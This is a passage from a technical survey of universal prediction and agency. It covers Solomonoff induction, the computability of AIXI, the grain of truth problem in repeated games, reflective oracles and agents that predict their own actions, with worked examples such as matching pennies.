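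The fair coin is one of $M$'s hypotheses, with some weight $c$, so $M$ gives the first $t$ bits of $z$ a probability of at least $c\,2^{-t}$ as well as at most $2^{-t}$. This is possible only if the probability that $M$ gives to each actual bit approaches 1/2. In the long run, $M$'s predictions for $z$ are therefore close to those of a fair coin, and its log loss is about the same. But a gambler who always bet on the bit to which $M$ gives the higher probability would lose every bet where the two probabilities differ.

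### A world that contains the predictor

A box that reads the predictor's forecast and prints the less likely bit would produce $z$. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) remark in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* that someone could do this to a real predictor. Apart from the predictor, the box needs only a few parts.

Besides ruling out hostile boxes, this shows that no hypothesis contains a working copy of the predictor, meaning one that reproduces the predictor's forecasts after every possible history. If some program in the class did contain one, a few extra instructions would turn it into a program for $z$, and there is no program for $z$.

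The predictor can still converge in some worlds that contain it. If the box instead prints the *more* likely bit, then with the original toy mixture it prints 1 forever, because the forecast for 1 stays above one half. The hypothesis "always 1" predicts this sequence perfectly, although it includes neither a box nor a predictor. The convergence theorem needs a hypothesis that gives the right probabilities for the data, but that hypothesis can be completely wrong about where the data come from.

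Fallenstein and colleagues explain the gap in terms of computing power. Solomonoff induction has to work out what each hypothesis predicts without getting stuck on programs that run forever. It could do so with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. But a world that contains the predictor also contains the oracle, and the oracle can't determine whether machines that use it stop.

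### How incomputable the agents are

The *arithmetical hierarchy* measures these differences in power. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how many alternating claims of "there is" and "for every" come before a check that a computer can do. A program halts if there is a step at which it halts, so "Does this program halt?" is a $\Sigma_1$ question. A program prints symbols forever if, for every number $n$, there is a step by which it has printed $n$ symbols, so "Does this program print symbols forever?" is a $\Pi_2$ question, with two alternating claims beginning with "for every". The class $\Delta_n$ contains the questions that have both a $\Sigma_n$ and a $\Pi_n$ form. $\Delta_1$ contains the questions a computer can decide, and $\Delta_2$ contains the limit-computable ones.

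Solomonoff's $M$ is lower semicomputable ($\Sigma_1$), and its forecasts for the next symbol are limit-computable ($\Delta_2$). The adversarial sequence $z$ is also limit-computable, because constructing it only requires comparing those forecasts with 1/2. A world can therefore fall outside the hypothesis class while being only slightly beyond computable.

Leike and Hutter prove the following bounds for planning agents with an infinite horizon and discounted rewards. "Hard" means at least as difficult as every question at that level.

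| Agent | Exactly the best action | An action within $\varepsilon$ of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | $\Delta_2$ | $\Delta_1$ |
| AIXI, recursive definition of value | $\Delta_3$, $\Sigma_1$-hard | $\Delta_2$, $\Sigma_1$-hard |
| AIXI, original definition of value | $\Delta_4$, $\Pi_2$-hard | $\Delta_3$, $\Pi_2$-hard |

The top row shows what planning alone adds, because this agent has nothing to learn. It can calculate the value of each action to any precision, so the only remaining problem is exact ties. Accepting any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best removes this problem and brings the agent down to $\Delta_1$.

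AIXI's value as originally defined is harder to compute because, to plan as if its survival were certain, the agent has to separate programs that print forever from those that eventually stop printing, which is a $\Pi_2$ question. Leike and Hutter find the same increase in difficulty in pure prediction. Removing from $M$ every program that prints only finitely many symbols leaves a mixture that is not limit-computable for some choices of universal machine. Their proof uses programs that print another 0 each time they confirm one more case of a $\Pi_2$ claim. Such a program prints forever exactly when the claim is true, so anyone who could approximate the mixture could settle the claim.

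The lower bounds for AIXI also hold for a specially chosen universal machine, and they don't always match the upper bounds. Leike and Hutter show that exact AIXI under the recursive definition is incomputable and no harder than $\Delta_3$, which leaves open whether it is limit-computable. The difficulty doesn't come from pursuing reward, since *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) finds that finite-horizon agents that seek information instead are at $\Delta_3$, with near-optimal versions at $\Delta_2$.

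Even the easiest version of AIXI in the table is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem, which matters when the world contains a second agent of the same kind.

### Learning to predict another learner

Economists had already studied this situation without computability theory. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and has beliefs about the others' strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives the probabilities of a player's next move after any history. Each player plays a best response to its beliefs, discounting future payoffs.

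Their theorem requires the players' beliefs to be compatible with the strategies they actually use. A sufficient condition, called the grain of truth condition, is that each player gives some positive probability, however small, to the others' actual strategies. The players then come to forecast future play accurately and end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain by changing only its own strategy. They don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

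The theorem also holds under a weaker condition, *absolute continuity*, which requires every event with positive probability under the actual strategies to have positive probability under each player's beliefs. Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, call this innocuous for a finite number of rounds, where it just ensures that players can update by Bayes's rule. In an infinite game it is much stronger, because it also covers events that nobody can observe in finite time.

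Suppose, for example, that a player watches a fair coin and starts with a uniform prior over its bias. The long-run share of heads will be exactly one half with probability one, but the player gives that event probability zero because a uniform prior gives zero probability to any single value. Absolute continuity therefore fails, yet the player's forecasts still converge to 1/2. This shows that the condition, though sufficient for learning, is not necessary.

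A player who updates its beliefs and responds to them is also following a strategy, and the other players' beliefs must include that strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the *grain of truth problem* as the search for a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. The class of all possible strategies contains these best responses, but it is uncountable, so no useful prior gives every member positive weight.

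Some small classes of strategies do contain a best response to every prior over the class. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. A player who defected early, expecting the other to do the same, may now find it worthwhile to cooperate again in case the other is playing tit-for-tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class defects unprovoked and later cooperates.

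### Matching pennies

Matching pennies has no small class of this sort. Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each believes the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and starts with a uniform prior over that bias. After $n$ rounds in which the other player has shown $h$ heads, each player's forecast for heads is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Neither believes the other reacts to anything, so the best response is to bet on the forecast. Anna plays the side she thinks Ben is more likely to show, and Ben plays the opposite of the side he thinks Anna is more likely to show. Both play heads when the forecast is exactly even.

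| Round | Anna's forecast that Ben plays heads | Anna plays | Ben's forecast that Anna plays heads | Ben plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | heads | Anna |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 2/3 | tails | Ben |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | 3/4 | tails | Ben |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | 4/5 | tails | Anna |
| 5 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 | tails | Anna |
| 6 | 2/7 | tails | 4/7 | tails | Anna |
| 7 | 1/4 | tails | 1/2 | heads | Ben |
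| 8 | 1/3 | tails | 4/9 | heads | Ben |

Both players reason correctly from false beliefs. Ben counts Anna's heads and tails and plays against the majority, which no biased coin does, and Anna's strategy isn't a biased coin either. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use this kind of belief to illustrate how hard the grain of truth condition is to satisfy. They also note that in games like this one, when players respond to each other's past frequencies, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, which here is half heads and half tails. So both forecasts drift towards 1/2, even though the history determines each player's next move in every round.

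Both players fail to predict the next move, but this hurts them only if somebody exploits it. Each has won four of the eight rounds, as two fair coins would on average, so an outsider who looked only at averages might conclude that both had learned to play well.

Anna could try to exploit it by adding the hypothesis "Ben counts my moves and plays against the majority". She would soon predict him exactly and win every round. But her new strategy, which simulates Ben's counting and matches the result, is outside Ben's beliefs. If Ben adds that strategy to his beliefs, he can simulate Anna simulating him, and Anna's beliefs then leave out his new strategy. Each improvement produces a best response that the other player hasn't considered.

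### Two impossibility theorems

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that no cleverly chosen class can avoid the problem if it has certain natural properties. He considers games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who commits to a move in advance can guarantee itself strictly less than the other player can hold it down to. Matching pennies is such a game. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise his result, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

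- Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- The class stays the same under simple modifications of its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every randomising strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the class.

For matching pennies, the argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose that Anna's nearly best response is a strategy $\pi$ in the class. The third property provides a deterministic strategy $\pi'$ that only makes moves $\pi$ also makes fairly often. The second lets Ben compute the next move of $\pi'$ and play the opposite side. Against this Ben, Anna loses every round if she follows $\pi'$. But by the first property she learns to predict Ben, so she could beat him by matching his move. This makes $\pi'$ a bad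 response to what she has learned. So is $\pi$, since it makes the same losing moves a fixed fraction of the time. Ben's strategy plays the role that the sequence $z$ played against the mixture.

A class can avoid this result if it lacks one of the properties. The reflective-oracle class lacks the third, because some of its strategies randomise in a way that no deterministic member can follow.

Foster and Young make no assumptions about classes or priors. Their players may hold any beliefs, use any learning rule and give the future any weight. Foster and Young instead restrict the payoffs. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. Each player sees only its own payoffs, but all players know the distribution they came from.

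In their example the prizes are an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a Coke and a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes them. Suppose the history leads Ben to forecast heads with probability 0.127. A perfectly rational player randomises only when its two options are worth exactly the same, so Ben would randomise only if his tastes for the four outcomes, weighted by 0.127 and 0.873, made his options exactly equal. Only finitely many histories can occur by any given round, so there are only finitely many forecasts he could have made. If his tastes are drawn at random, the probability that they make his options exactly equal at any of those forecasts is zero.

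So with probability one, neither player ever randomises. If both were good forecasters, each would be nearly certain of the other's next move, and whoever was about to lose would switch sides, making the other's forecast wrong. This argument assumes that the players care only about the current round. James Jordan had used similar reasoning in 1993, and Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead. They conclude that, with probability one, some player never learns to predict, meaning that its average squared forecasting error does not go to zero. In an early version of the paper, they claim that at least one forecast is badly wrong in almost every period. In the abstract of the published version, *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, they claim only that this happens a positive fraction of the time.

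Together with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, this means that for almost all draws of the payoffs, at least one player lacks a grain of truth, since otherwise both would have learned to predict each other. But the result depends heavily on exact optimisation. If the random additions to the payoffs are tiny and the players accept any response within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best, both can toss fair coins forever and forecast each other perfectly by assigning probability 1/2 every time.

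### AIXI against AIXI

Two copies of AIXI playing matching pennies are in the same position as Anna and Ben, although AIXI's hypothesis class is vastly larger. To keep the proof simple, suppose each agent cares only about the current round and knows the rules, so it is uncertain only about the other's moves. Both break ties by a fixed rule, so neither randomises.

First suppose that each agent has a hypothesis of positive weight that predicts the other's moves with certainty. By the bound on total error, from some round onwards each agent assigns probability above one half to the other's actual move. Each therefore picks the winning reply, so both win every round from then on, which is impossible.

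It is also impossible for just one of them to have such a hypothesis. If only the matching agent had it, that agent would win every round from some point on, so the two agents' moves would be identical from then on. The program that predicts the opponent's moves would therefore also predict the matching agent's moves, once the earlier moves were added as a fixed list. Because the opponent uses the same universal class, this modified program is one of its hypotheses too, and the opponent would learn to win, which contradicts the matching agent winning every round. If only the mismatching agent had such a hypothesis, the same argument works with the program's outputs reversed. So neither agent has any hypothesis that predicts the other with certainty.

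This proof doesn't cover agents with longer horizons, which might lose a round on purpose to gain something later. The computability results give a more general reason why AIXI falls outside its own hypotheses. A deterministic hypothesis that reproduced AIXI's reply to every history would be a program for AIXI's policy, but even near-optimal AIXI is incomputable, at least for the universal machine in Leike and Hutter's proof. Leike and colleagues regard this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers, so it can't be part of one of them.

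AIXI loses the guarantee here that its forecasts will become accurate, though they may become accurate anyway. Suppose two copies of AIXI play the prisoner's dilemma and both settle into defecting. "The other player always defects" is a very short program that predicts every later move correctly, although it would be wrong about what the other agent would do after a different history. Proving that an agent does badly requires showing what it will do, as Wyeth and Hutter try to do for an agent that predicts its own actions.

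A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Leike and colleagues point out that when the agents also have to learn the rules of the game, a Bayesian agent may avoid a harmless action forever, like the agent that never pressed the right button.

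## Reflective oracles: predictors that can answer questions about themselves

The diagonal arguments against universal predictors all use a program that gets a definite forecast of its own behaviour and then does something else. These arguments fail if the predictor may answer some questions at random. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) used this idea to define a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device.

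### The liar program

A query to a reflective oracle is the question of whether a program $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than a threshold $p$ between 0 and 1. $T$ may toss coins and query the same oracle, even about $T$ itself, because a program can reproduce its own code. For a program that always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability is exactly $p$, either answer is acceptable, and the oracle may pick one at random. Each call gets a fresh random choice, so a program that repeats such a query may get different answers.

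An oracle without this freedom leads to a contradiction. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an oracle that reports a program's output if the program halts, and answers arbitrarily if it runs forever. A program can ask this oracle for its own output and then output the opposite. That program always halts, so the oracle has to report its output correctly, but any answer the oracle gives makes the program output something else.

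Similarly, the liar program queries a reflective oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability $q$, the liar outputs 1 with probability $1-q$.

- If $1-q>\tfrac12$, the oracle must always answer yes. Then $q=1$ and the liar never outputs 1, which is a contradiction.
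- If $1-q<\tfrac12$, the oracle must always answer no. Then $q=0$ and the liar always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction.

That leaves $1-q=\tfrac12$. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the liar outputs 1 half the time. Either answer is allowed because this probability equals the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same two contradictions rule out everything except $1-q=0.3$, so the liar outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7. Other programs can still estimate the liar's output probability by binary search, because a query with threshold 0.29 always gets a yes and one with threshold 0.31 always gets a no. Only the query at exactly 0.3, which the liar uses, gets a random answer.

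The probabilities needn't be simple fractions. Suppose a program sends the query twice with threshold 1/2 and outputs 1 only if both answers are no. It outputs 1 with probability $(1-q)^2$. This again has to equal 1/2, so $q=1-1/\sqrt2\approx0.29$.

A program may also run forever without producing any output. The full rule covers this case:

$$P(T=1)>p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{yes},\qquad P(T=0)>1-p\;\Rightarrow\;\text{no}.$$

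If $T$ outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle must answer yes below 0.2 and no above 0.5. In between, the rule doesn't determine the answer. In the stricter version of the definition, the oracle has a single cutoff in that range and answers yes below it and no above it. With a cutoff of 0.4, the oracle answers as if $T$ output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which divides the 0.3 probability of never stopping between the two outputs.

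### Why such an oracle exists

One liar is easy to satisfy, but the oracle has to satisfy the rule for every program at once, and the programs may query it about each other. The proof in *Reflective Oracles* uses two infinite tables. One gives the probability of a yes for every program and threshold. The other gives the probability that each program outputs 1. A half-finished computation counts as a program too, so it has its own entry. Start with any guess at both tables and correct it as follows:

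1. In the first table, enter 1 wherever the program's probability is above the threshold and 0 wherever it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. In the second table, look at each program's next step. After an ordinary step, copy the entry of the half-finished program that results. For a coin toss, average the entries for the two outcomes. For an oracle call, average them using the probability of a yes from the first table. If the program stops, enter its output.

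Because ties leave a choice, each guess has a set of possible corrections. A pair of tables that is one of its own corrections is a fixed point and gives a reflective oracle.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in Ky Fan's version for infinitely many dimensions, guarantees a fixed point, a table that is among its own corrections, under three conditions. The possible tables must form a compact convex set, which they do because every entry lies between 0 and 1 and the average of two tables is another table. The corrections of each guess must form a non-empty, closed and convex set. And if a sequence of guesses and their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections must be a correction of the limit of the guesses.

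The liar shows why the proof needs random answers. As its probability of outputting 1 rises past 1/2, the correct answer jumps from no to yes. But the liar does the opposite of what the oracle answers, so the probability of a yes must fall steadily from 1 to 0 over the same range. If the oracle could not answer randomly, a graph of the correct answer would have a gap at 1/2, and the falling line would pass through it. Random answers fill the gap, so the line meets the graph at 1/2, where the oracle answers yes half the time.

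The proof shows that an oracle exists but doesn't give a way to find one, so Leike and colleagues give a search procedure. At stage $k$, the search assigns draft answers, in multiples of $2^{-k}$, to the first $k$ queries on a fixed list. It runs each program for at most $k$ steps, which is enough to check whether the draft breaks the rule. If the draft passes, the search extends it to stage $k+1$ and refines the earlier answers slightly. If no extension passes, the search backtracks and tries another draft. Each stage has only finitely many drafts, so the search backtracks to any given stage finitely often, and the answers eventually converge. At least one reflective oracle is therefore limit-computable.

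It follows that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide which ordinary programs halt. Such a program would also work with the limit-computable oracle. A halting test is enough to calculate a limit-computable function to any chosen precision, so a new liar could calculate the oracle's answer about itself instead of asking for it, and then do the opposite. The calculation involves no randomness, so the liar's output would be certain and the oracle would have to answer correctly every time, which is impossible.

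### Players as ordinary programs

Game theory normally starts from a list of players and treats them differently from everything else in the world. In *Reflective Oracles*, a player is a piece of code inside a larger program that describes the world. The player chooses between two actions by comparing their causal consequences. It uses the oracle to do this rather than running the world program, since the world may contain another player that is trying to run the first player's code.

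Suppose that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the actions are heads and tails. The player writes a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(\text{heads})-u(\text{tails})+1}{2},$$

where $u$ is the expected utility of each action. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better. The player queries whether $E$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then plays heads on a yes and tails on a no. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

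In matching pennies, where Anna wants the coins to match, let $a$ and $b$ be Anna's and Ben's probabilities of playing heads. Anna's expected utility is $b$ for heads and $1-b$ for tails, so her program outputs 1 with probability $b$. Ben's outputs 1 with probability $1-a$. If $a$ were above 1/2, Ben would always play tails, so Anna would too, making $a$ zero, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction rules out $a$ below 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to $b$. So both players play heads with probability 1/2, as in the game's only Nash equilibrium. The randomness comes from the oracle, not from any instruction in the players' programs.

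This holds for any number of players. Their play is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle's answers to their queries follow its rule. Every equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs also corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. This game has three equilibria: both keep left, both keep right, or both toss a coin. Each corresponds to a different oracle, so the choice of oracle determines which equilibrium the drivers play.

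Conversely, for a finite set of queries whose programs send only a limited number of queries within the set, finding consistent oracle answers amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. An algorithm for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers. The liar that sends the same query twice becomes a game with five players. One player's mixed strategy represents the oracle's answer, and two others copy it to provide two independent samples. Each copier plays a variant of matching pennies against one of the remaining two players, which forces the copier to use the right probability.

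### Solomonoff induction with itself on the list

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build a version of Solomonoff induction. Each hypothesis is a program that reads the bits so far and outputs the next one, possibly after consulting the oracle. Some of these programs never stop, so the predictor first turns each program $M$ into one that almost surely stops:

1. Toss a fair coin. On heads, query whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, and output the answer.
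2. On tails, send the same query, but use the answer to move the threshold to 3/4 or 1/4. Then toss the coin again and continue the binary search.

If $M$ outputs 1 with probability 0.7, the search returns yes at 1/2, no at 3/4, yes at 5/8 and yes at 11/16. The new program outputs these answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and so on. The probabilities of the yes answers are the terms in the binary expansion of 0.7, so they sum to 0.7 and the new program behaves exactly like $M$. It needs two queries on average.

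The predictor then picks one of the repaired programs at random according to the prior, and accepts it with the probability that the program would have produced the bits seen so far. If it rejects the program, it picks again. This samples from the Bayesian posterior. With the toy hypotheses used earlier and the data 1 1, "always 1" is picked and accepted with probability 1/2 × 1 and "fair coin" with probability 1/4 × 1/4, which gives the same odds of eight to one. The predictor then outputs the accepted program's next bit.

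A program with oracle access can carry out all of these steps, so the predictor is one of its own hypotheses. The hostile box that prints the less likely bit is another. Fallenstein and colleagues state that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every world that a program with oracle access can simulate, including the one with the box.

An example with invented numbers shows how the box loses its advantage. Suppose the predictor gives the box a weight of 0.2, and its other hypotheses together give the next bit a probability of 0.9 of being 1. The overall forecast is at least 0.72 whatever the box does, so the oracle answers that 1 is more likely and the box prints 0. By Bayes's rule, the box's weight rises to about 0.71. If the other hypotheses still favour 1 as strongly, the forecast for the next bit is

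$$0.71\,b+0.29\times0.9,$$

where $b$ is the probability that the box prints 1. If the forecast were above 1/2, $b$ would be 0 and the forecast would be only 0.26. If it were below 1/2, $b$ would be 1 and the forecast would be 0.97. So the forecast must be exactly 1/2, which makes $b$ about 0.34. As the box's weight approaches 1, $b$ approaches 1/2 too.

Unlike the similar forecasts of Solomonoff's original mixture, the reflective predictor's forecast of 1/2 is correct, because its adversary has become a fair coin.

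### An optimal agent inside its own class

Leike and colleagues extend this from predictors to agents. They fix one reflective oracle and list every program that can consult it. Each program describes an environment, and the oracle fills in any missing probability as above. This class of environments contains every computable environment. It also contains the agent's own mixture over the class, weighted towards short programs.

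The best policy for that mixture has to belong to the class too. The agent can calculate each action's expected future reward to any precision, because later rewards count for less and less and it can stop once the rest are negligible. Exact ties are still a problem, which Leike and Hutter avoided for AIXI by accepting actions slightly worse than the best. The reflective agent instead turns the difference between the two actions' values into the probability of a program's output, as Anna did, and asks the oracle whether that probability is above 1/2. The agent always takes the better action if there is one. In a tie, the oracle's answer may be random, but either action is then optimal.

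The optimal policy is therefore a program with access to the oracle. An environment containing another agent of this kind is also such a program, so it has positive weight in the first agent's prior. This gives both agents the grain of truth that two copies of AIXI can lack. With the limit-computable oracle, the policy is also limit-computable and is exactly optimal for its class.

Simplicity weights complicate the proof that the mixture belongs to the class. They may add up to less than one, and a program may be able to approximate them only from below. The mixture forecasts the next symbol by dividing its probability for the longer history by its probability for the shorter one, and a rising estimate of the shorter history's probability pushes the ratio down. Wyeth and colleagues solve this, for a mixture over strategies, with a program that has access to its own code. The program gets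 the divisor by querying the oracle about its own earlier forecasts, which avoids the infinite regress of running a copy of itself.

### Learning to play an equilibrium

The easiest result is for agents that already know the game and each other's policies. Leike and colleagues show that all of these agents can follow optimal policies at once, and that these policies form an equilibrium even after histories that never happen.

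Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who must learn each other's policies in a known repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium if each has a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues took this theorem to apply directly to Bayesian agents that know one another to be Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later pointed out that the earlier paper neither built the required class of strategies nor proved the result. They build the class, prove the result, and show that the players needn't know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

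This depends on how the agents break ties. Once Anna expects Ben to play heads half the time, always playing heads is also a best response. But nothing guarantees that an optimal strategy with a fixed tie-breaking rule belongs to the class, so Ben might never learn to predict it. The theorem covers agents that leave ties to the oracle. Foster and Young's impossibility result doesn't apply to these agents. Its random payoffs can be any real numbers, so exact ties are extremely rare, whereas the oracle can fill in missing probabilities so that two actions have exactly the same value.

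If the agents also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough to ensure that they approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give an example in which one player repeats heads, heads, tails forever and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by changing its strategy, but each has a prior that assigns very high probability to a world where deviating ends all future reward. Their current strategies already bring some reward, so neither player deviates. Both forecast their own results correctly but never come near an equilibrium.

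*Thompson sampling* avoids this trap. The agent picks one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again, rather than averaging over all its hypotheses. Suppose a player gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that deviating is disastrous. A Bayesian player may never deviate, in which case its weights never change. A Thompson sampler picks a different hypothesis about once in a hundred draws, so it has a 63% chance of picking one in its first hundred draws. If that hypothesis recommends deviating, the player deviates and sees what happens.

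The agent has to stick with each choice long enough for the results to matter. The standard period lasts until only a small fraction of the discounted future remains. With a discount of 1% per step and a fraction of 5%, this takes about 300 steps. The fraction shrinks over time.

If every player uses Thompson sampling over the reflective class, the probability that a given player's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response approaches 1, for any $\varepsilon>0$. The players don't need to know the game, or even that other players exist. But they may respond badly after histories that never occur, since they get no data about those.

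The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds if the forbidden action really is dangerous. An agent that tries the action and loses all future reward counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better. A Thompson sampling agent gets the guarantee by taking risks that a cautious Bayesian agent would refuse.

### Games with more than two actions

The original oracle answers questions about a single bit, but players in a game may have different numbers of moves, and the environment's percepts belong to neither player's set of moves. Leike and colleagues handled larger sets by encoding each action and percept in binary. Wyeth and colleagues instead define the oracle for any finite alphabet.

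This requires one more condition: the probabilities an oracle assigns to a program's possible moves must add up to 1. Suppose a program plays rock with probability 0.2, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.1, and runs forever the rest of the time. An oracle that treated each move separately could add the missing 0.4 to each of the three, making their probabilities 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. Wyeth and colleagues repeat the fixed-point argument with the new condition built into the tables, and they adapt the search procedure to show that some oracle satisfying the new definition is limit-computable.

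They also let the oracle distinguish between types of output, so that it divides one player's missing probability only among that player's moves. Separate oracles for the players wouldn't work, since each would have to answer questions about programs that consult the others.

With these changes, the results for Thompson sampling cover any computable game with finitely many players, actions and percepts. The game can be a single endless one in which nothing repeats, and each player may see only its own actions and percepts. With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too. The class of environments then lies strictly between the computable and the limit-computable ones, and it doesn't contain the much harder problems that come up in AIXI's original definition.

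### Querying the predictor directly

A reflective oracle answers questions about every program, and the universal predictor is one of the programs that use it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, presents the *reflective universal inductor*, which has no separate oracle. Programs query the predictor itself. The predictor is a mixture over programs whose behaviour depends on the mixture's forecasts, so the forecasts must satisfy an equation in which they appear on both sides.

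A toy version needs only two programs of equal weight. One always outputs 1. The other draws a random bit from the predictor's forecast and outputs the opposite. If $f$ is the predicted probability of a 1, the mixture requires

$$f=\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12(1-f),$$

so $f=2/3$. If the next bit is 0, only the second program survives. The equation becomes $f=1-f$, and the forecast drops to 1/2.

With a reflective oracle, it takes a separate argument to show that the mixture belongs to the class, but here a program that passes on the predictor's forecasts is already one of the hypotheses. However, a program here cannot query an oracle about one particular other program. It can only query the mixture's forecast of what will happen next, which combines all the hypotheses. This suits agents that predict their own actions along with everything else.

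When programs can query the predictor, more than one forecast can be consistent. For example, a mixture might give a weight of 0.8 to a program that outputs whichever bit the predictor assigns the higher probability, and 0.2 to a fair coin. A forecast of 0.9 for the bit 1 is consistent because the program then outputs 1, but a forecast of 0.1 is also consistent because the program then outputs 0.

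### One oracle for everyone

Reflective oracles have the same ambiguity. One example is a program that does the reverse of the liar. It queries the oracle about whether its own output is 1 with probability above 1/2, and outputs 1 if the answer is yes. An oracle is right about this program if it always answers yes, always answers no, or answers by tossing a fair coin.

An oracle has even more freedom in its answers about programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues show that it can assign such a program any output probabilities, so for every probability distribution over sequences, some oracle lets a program reproduce it. These answers could even encode which ordinary programs halt, although such an oracle couldn't be limit-computable. No single oracle lets programs reproduce every distribution. Every oracle lets them reproduce the computable ones, but it is an open question which others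 they can reproduce with every oracle.

All the theorems about interacting agents assume that the agents share one oracle. Suppose the two drivers have different oracles, one predicting that everybody keeps left and the other that everybody keeps right. Each driver is certain of what the other will do and chooses the best reply to it, so they crash. Further experience helps only if each driver's hypotheses include a good description of the other, and they may not include a policy that relies on a different oracle. Players need some way to settle on the same Nash equilibrium, and a shared oracle fixes that choice before the game begins.

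Wyeth and colleagues consider this assumption critical but hard to justify for human players. They speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for one agent that models only itself and its surroundings, because the agent can use its own oracle for both. The convergence results still hold if the real environment uses no oracle, as long as that environment is in the class.

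Nobody has a reflective oracle, and limit-computability doesn't help much in building one. By stage 10, the search has covered ten queries, each with 1,025 possible answers, which gives about $10^{30}$ possible drafts. The programs in those queries have run for at most ten steps. The search may revise a draft at any later stage, and its output doesn't show when an answer is final. Two agents that stopped the same search at different times could therefore get different answers, which would violate the assumption that they share an oracle.

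Small finite cases are easier because they reduce to finding equilibria of ordinary games. In larger cases, Fallenstein and colleagues say that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors. An agent with a reflective oracle avoids this uncertainty about programs that always stop, because it can find their output probabilities to any precision.

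Reflective AIXI also keeps the Cartesian boundary. It can model a world that contains a perfect copy of itself, but it still assumes that its own next action will be the one it chooses, so as a clean-up robot it would keep going back to the contaminated rooms. In one respect it is even less able than AIXI to represent its own death, because the oracle fills in all the missing probability that could have represented the end of its experience. Every hypothesis therefore predicts that percepts will keep arriving forever.

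## Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI keeps returning to the contaminated rooms because it plans its next action but never predicts it. An obvious remedy is for the agent to predict its actions the same way it predicts percepts, so that its hypotheses must also explain its own behaviour. Researchers have proposed several such agents, which differ in whether they have one set of beliefs about themselves and their surroundings or two, and in how much of their own future they assume they will control.

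### Joint AIXI

The most direct version is *joint AIXI*, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse. It applies Solomonoff's mixture $\xi_U$ to the whole history, actions and percepts alike. To forecast the next percept, it conditions on the history and the action:

$$\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)=\frac{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_te_t)}{\xi_U(h_{<t}a_t)}.$$

It then plans against these forecasts as AIXI does, choosing the best action at every future step.

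Like AIXI, this agent is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. The process that generates its actions is therefore outside the hypothesis class, so the usual convergence guarantee doesn't cover the whole history. The agent might still learn to predict the percepts, since a simple environment stays simple whatever the agent does. To find out whether it can, Wyeth and Hutter make no assumptions about the actions and let an adversary pick them.

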